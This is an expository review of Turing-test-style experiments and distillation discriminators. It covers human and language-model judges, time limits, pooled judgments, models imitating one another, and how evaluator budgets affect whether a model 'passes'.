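*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) describes a later replication in which 205 participants played 396 games of 15 minutes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so the useful comparison is Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, which played a humanlike character in both the five-minute and 15-minute games. Interrogators recruited through the same website identified it correctly in about 35% of the shorter games and 44% of the longer ones. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* describes models as passing at both lengths.

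The extra time seems to have helped the interrogators, but it also brought LLaMA closer to passing in the framework's sense, because its distinction fell from 0.30 to 0.12. A larger budget can't hurt the best possible evaluator, but people may judge differently when they have more time. The change could also be chance, since with about a hundred games at each length, a difference of nine percentage points would be only 1.3 standard errors.

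Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit. Interrogators talked to a person and to GPT-4-Turbo, an older model than GPT-4.5, for as long as they liked. They took about 14 minutes on average, and 36 of 37 told them apart correctly. For comparison, the team used Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the interrogator has to say which of two people is the woman. Only 16 of 37 interrogators got this right, so GPT-4-Turbo fooled far fewer interrogators than the men did.

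Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other studies found that models pass. Their experiment can't establish this, because the model, its instructions and the participants also differed from those in the earlier studies. In their games, the time an interrogator took didn't predict whether the answer was right. But this is weak evidence that time doesn't matter, because interrogators chose when to stop, and those who found the decision hard probably took longer. To measure the effect of time, an experimenter has to assign it at random.

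Reading or hearing more of a conversation doesn't always help people tell humans from machines. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell human online discussions from ones that language models had generated. Longer threads were not significantly easier to judge (p = 0.36). Success peaked at eight posts and fell to near chance at 16, perhaps because readers lost focus. *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, also found no significant trend in accuracy with dialogue length. A longer transcript contains at least as much evidence as a shorter one, but people may not use it all.

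### Pooling the answers of many judges

Combining many judges' answers can reveal a signal too weak for one judge to detect. In *Human or Machine?*, which shares its title with the speech study, Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026) tested this with university problems in game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. They collected problems from professors at five American universities and had GPT-5 write others, using either a short prompt or a long one with detailed guidelines. Another language model then rewrote all the problems in a uniform style, so judges would have to rely on the content.

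The 67 judges were students who had taken game theory, 35 of them in doctoral programmes. Each classified 40 problems as human- or machine-written and earned 50 cents for every correct answer. Some judges also saw solutions, all written by the same language model.

The 67 judges were right 50.9% of the time on average. Their individual scores ranged from 30% to 70%, about what guessing would produce. They answered "human" for 56.9% of the professors' problems and 55.0% of GPT-5's. The distinction for a judge who sees one problem is therefore 0.019, so GPT-5 passes at ε = 0.05.

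Pooling judges' answers can reveal accuracy slightly above chance. If each judge were right 53% of the time, one judge would average 21.2 correct answers on 40 problems, compared with 20 from guessing. Luck typically shifts such a score by about 3, so the judge would look like a guesser. Together, the 67 judges would get about 1,420 of their 2,680 answers right, compared with 1,340 from guessing, and luck typically shifts that total by only 26. Pooling helps because the number of extra correct answers grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

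This calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but several judges saw the same problem, and the same feature could have misled them all. Golub and colleagues therefore kept the judges' answers fixed and shuffled the labels that mark which problems humans wrote. If GPT-5's problems came from the same distribution as the professors', the true labels should fit the answers no better than shuffled ones usually do. Fewer than 2% of 10,000 shuffles fitted as well as the true labels (p = 0.014). Golub and colleagues conclude that the two sets differ in aggregate even though no individual judge can tell them apart.

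That p-value probably overstates the evidence. Shuffles that label half of the problems as human should average 50% accuracy, but the paper's shuffles averaged 48.8%. The judges' 50.9% is less than one standard error above 50%. The judges worked in three groups with different materials, and no group shows a significant difference by itself (p = 0.105, 0.488 and 0.404). The pooled test is significant only when it combines problems from the short and long prompts. For the two groups that saw problems from the long prompt, p is 0.14.

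Judges who saw solutions and reported medium or high confidence provide somewhat better evidence. They were right in 53.4% of 920 answers, about two standard errors above 50%. Confident judges without solutions were right in exactly half of 558 answers, so Golub and colleagues infer that the signal lies in what the problems require someone to do. But with samples this small, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

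A simple classifier provides the clearest evidence that the sets differ. Golub and colleagues measured nine features of each problem and its solution, such as the number of words and equations. They trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, on four-fifths of the problems and tested it on the rest. It was right 70.0% of the time for problems from the long prompt and 66.7% for those from the short prompt. If we count a verdict of "human" as acceptance, these accuracies correspond to distinctions of 0.40 and 0.33, so GPT-5 fails by a wide margin.

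The most consistent clue was the length of the solution relative to the problem. On average, solutions to the professors' problems had 2.27 times as many words as the problems. The ratio was 1.96 for problems GPT-5 wrote with the short prompt and 1.66 for those it wrote with the long one. Human-written problems seem to require more reasoning for each word of setup.

The classifier learned from 144 labelled problems at a time, whereas the students received no feedback on individual answers. In the framework's terms, the classifier had a resource the students lacked, samples from which to learn an evaluator. Its advantage may not last, because it learned the distinguishing features of problems from one model with two prompts, and Golub and colleagues expect that other ways of producing problems could remove those features. They suggest that human judgments, though weaker, may be less affected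 by such changes.

People sometimes detect machine-written text better than software does. Golub and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fiedler and Döpke in which experienced thesis supervisors recognised machine-written passages with 57% accuracy, better than the study's automated detectors.

### Language models as judges

Language models can be worse judges than people. In the group chats of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people were 72.1% accurate at telling humans from AI systems, while AI examiners were 46.9% accurate. The AI systems' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', so message length alone would have provided a clue.

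In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), nine language models imitated and judged one another. The judge talked to an unknown partner, either another copy of itself or a different model imitating it, and had to decide which it was. In the main experiment of 2,160 games, the judge could ask up to 40 questions and chose when to stop.

The table shows how often each model fooled the others, how often it was right as a judge, and the average of the two. A judge that guesses is right 50% of the time. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the imitator could question a copy of the target before the game.

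| Model | Fooled the judge | Right as judge | Average | Fooled the judge after questioning the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 53.7% |
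| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 18.8% |

The averages rank the models in roughly the same order as public leaderboards, although the games use no fixed set of questions. A model can be good at imitating but poor at judging. GPT-5.4 was the best imitator, but as a judge it rejected almost every player. It accepted only 7 of 39 copies of itself and 2 of 38 imitations by Gemini. Its distinction between the two (the difference in acceptance rates) was therefore about 0.13, even though it rejected 95% of Gemini's imitations.

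Claude Opus 4.6 was a more discerning evaluator of Gemini, accepting 39 of 40 copies of itself but only 18 of 40 of Gemini's imitations, a distinction of 0.53. But it accepted all 40 of GPT-5.4's imitations. With a distinction of 0.025, GPT-5.4 passes at ε = 0.05, although 40 games of each kind are too few to be sure.

Changing the evaluator while keeping the imitator and the target the same shows how much the evaluator affects the result. In a smaller experiment that did this, Mitropolsky and colleagues found that Claude Opus and Gemini could separate the other models into better and worse imitators, while DeepSeek and Qwen could not rank them once ε was above zero.

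Asking more questions also helped, but only when the judge was strong. Mitropolsky and colleagues chose five pairs of models and fixed the number of questions at values from one to eight. Claude Opus's success rate at detecting Gemini rose from 40% with one question to 90% with three or more. Gemini's success rate at detecting Claude rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% with three to five questions. Ministral 8B was no better at detecting Gemini with eight questions than with one.

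In the main experiment, Claude could stop asking questions at any time, and it caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games (55%). When it had to ask at least three questions, it caught Gemini in 90% of games. The samples are small, but the gap suggests that a larger budget may not be enough if the judge decides too early.

The kind of question matters as well, and much of Claude's success as a judge depended on recognising its own style. In 88.5% of the games with classifiable questions, models looked for each other's habits of style or asked directly about identity. Mitropolsky and colleagues then told the judge to ignore such clues and to ask at least one question about a subject such as mathematics, science or coding. Claude caught Gemini in 1 of 25 games, down from 22 of 40. When also told to choose difficult questions, it caught Gemini in 5 of 25. It caught Qwen3 32B imitating Claude in 24 of 25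 games originally, 7 of 25 when told to ignore style and identity clues, and 15 of 25 when also told to choose difficult questions.

Letting the imitator question the target before the test gives the model's side extra samples. In principle, this can determine whether the imitator passes. For example, if every copy of the target gives the same password when asked, an imitator that has already asked for it can pass, while one that hasn't is easy to expose. As with extra compute, the chance to ask questions should never make the imitator do worse.

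Preliminary conversation sometimes made an imitation worse. Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus went from easy to detect to nearly undetectable, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse, and so did Ministral's imitation of Qwen. In ten transcripts from pairs where the conversation had hurt, Mitropolsky and colleagues found that the imitator sometimes reduced what it had seen to a checklist or a slogan, and then produced a caricature. When they fixed the number of preliminary questions, most of the effect appeared after the first one, and asking more didn't consistently help.

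### Discriminators trained on labelled answers

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) defines passing in terms of the evaluator's resources. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the answers of a larger "teacher". The evaluator questions one of the two, chosen by a coin flip, and guesses which it is. The student passes if no evaluator in a stated class, with at most q questions and computing time t, has an advantage above ε. The advantage is the difference between the evaluator's accuracy and 1/2, which is half of the distinction.

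Hasan wrote 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summaries and questions near the limits of what a model should answer. The teachers were 3-billion-parameter models from the Qwen and Llama families, and the students were smaller models from the same families. Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 4,000 of the prompts. To test whether a discriminator could still tell a student's answers from its teacher's, Hasan trained discriminators based on two language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. Each is given one prompt with one answer and predicts whether the teacher or the student wrote it.

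The table gives their accuracy, averaged over three training runs:

| Student | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before distillation | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Qwen after distillation | 59.8% | 55.3% |
| Llama before distillation | 64.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama after distillation | 54.5% | 49.9% |

Distillation made every student harder to detect, but whether a student passes still depends on the discriminator. At ε = 0.05, the distilled Llama student fails against DistilBERT, with a distinction of 0.09, but passes against RoBERTa, with a distinction of almost zero. RoBERTa's accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of 50% in all three runs, which may mean that its training failed, not that the student was undetectable. On the undistilled Qwen student, RoBERTa's accuracy varied by about 12 percentage points between runs that differed only in their random starting points. A single failed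 attempt to train a discriminator is therefore poor evidence that a student passes.

Hasan also used a Llama model as a judge, which was given the teacher's and student's answers to the same prompt and had to pick the teacher's. Such judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Hasan presented each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs where the judge chose the same answer twice. On these pairs, it was right 65.8% of the time for the original Qwen student and 58.1% after distillation. But these made up only 64% of all pairs before distillation and 53% after. If we count the remaining pairs as random guesses, the accuracies fall to 60.2% and 54.3%.

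An evaluator with a small advantage on single answers can gain a large one by asking many questions. DistilBERT recognises the distilled Qwen student's answers with 59.8% accuracy. If it is equally accurate on both models and its errors on different prompts are independent, a majority vote over 101 answers from the same source would identify the source about 98% of the time.

The definition includes budgets for questions and computing time, but the experiments compare different kinds of evaluator without varying either budget. They therefore can't show how a given evaluator's advantage grows with more questions or computing time.

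Hasan varies how many of the teacher's answers the student receives. The Qwen student's answers had an average similarity to the teacher's of 0.834 with 500 answers to randomly chosen prompts and 0.863 with 4,000, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in meaning. Choosing prompts on which the student and teacher disagreed most was no better overall than choosing them at random. For this comparison, Hasan reports similarity and agreement on features such as refusals, but not how easily the discriminators could recognise each student. Similar answers can still differ in format or caution in ways that reveal their source.

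### Students and discriminators that train together

Some methods use a discriminator to train the student as well as to test it. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method for when only the teacher's text is available, not its probabilities. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra part that scores each answer. It learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, while the student learns to raise its own scores. Both models learn from the student's latest answers, so the discriminator can adapt to new mistakes that a fixed set of examples wouldn't contain.

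Developers often train the discriminator for a while before training it against the student. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* does this, according to *TAD* (2026), which applies a related method to models that control robots. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) trains a student to write text in a few steps by filling in many missing words at once. It starts both the student and the discriminator as copies of the teacher, then trains only the discriminator at first. The researchers monitor the discriminator's accuracy throughout, because a discriminator that is always right or no better than chance gives the student little guidance.

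*TAD* does not give its discriminator this head start. Its student first trains on a different set of demonstrations, so it may not resemble the teacher at all. If the discriminator quickly tells them apart at that stage, it may only be detecting this initial difference, so its success is weak evidence of how closely the student will eventually match the teacher.

These training schedules divide compute between a student model and a discriminator that evaluates it, but their purpose is to produce a good student. If the discriminator can't tell the student's outputs from the target outputs when training ends, the student passes a discriminator that it was trained throughout to satisfy. A separate test would freeze the student and train a new discriminator on samples that the student hasn't seen.

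One could measure how the verdict depends on both budgets by training students with several amounts of compute, then training new discriminators against each student, also with several amounts. Murty and colleagues' advice that evaluation should keep pace with model development needs evidence of this kind, but few experiments vary the training compute of both students and discriminators. Hasan's comparison comes closest among the experiments described here. It includes students before and after distillation and two discriminators for each, but the discriminators differ in design, not in a controlled amount of compute.
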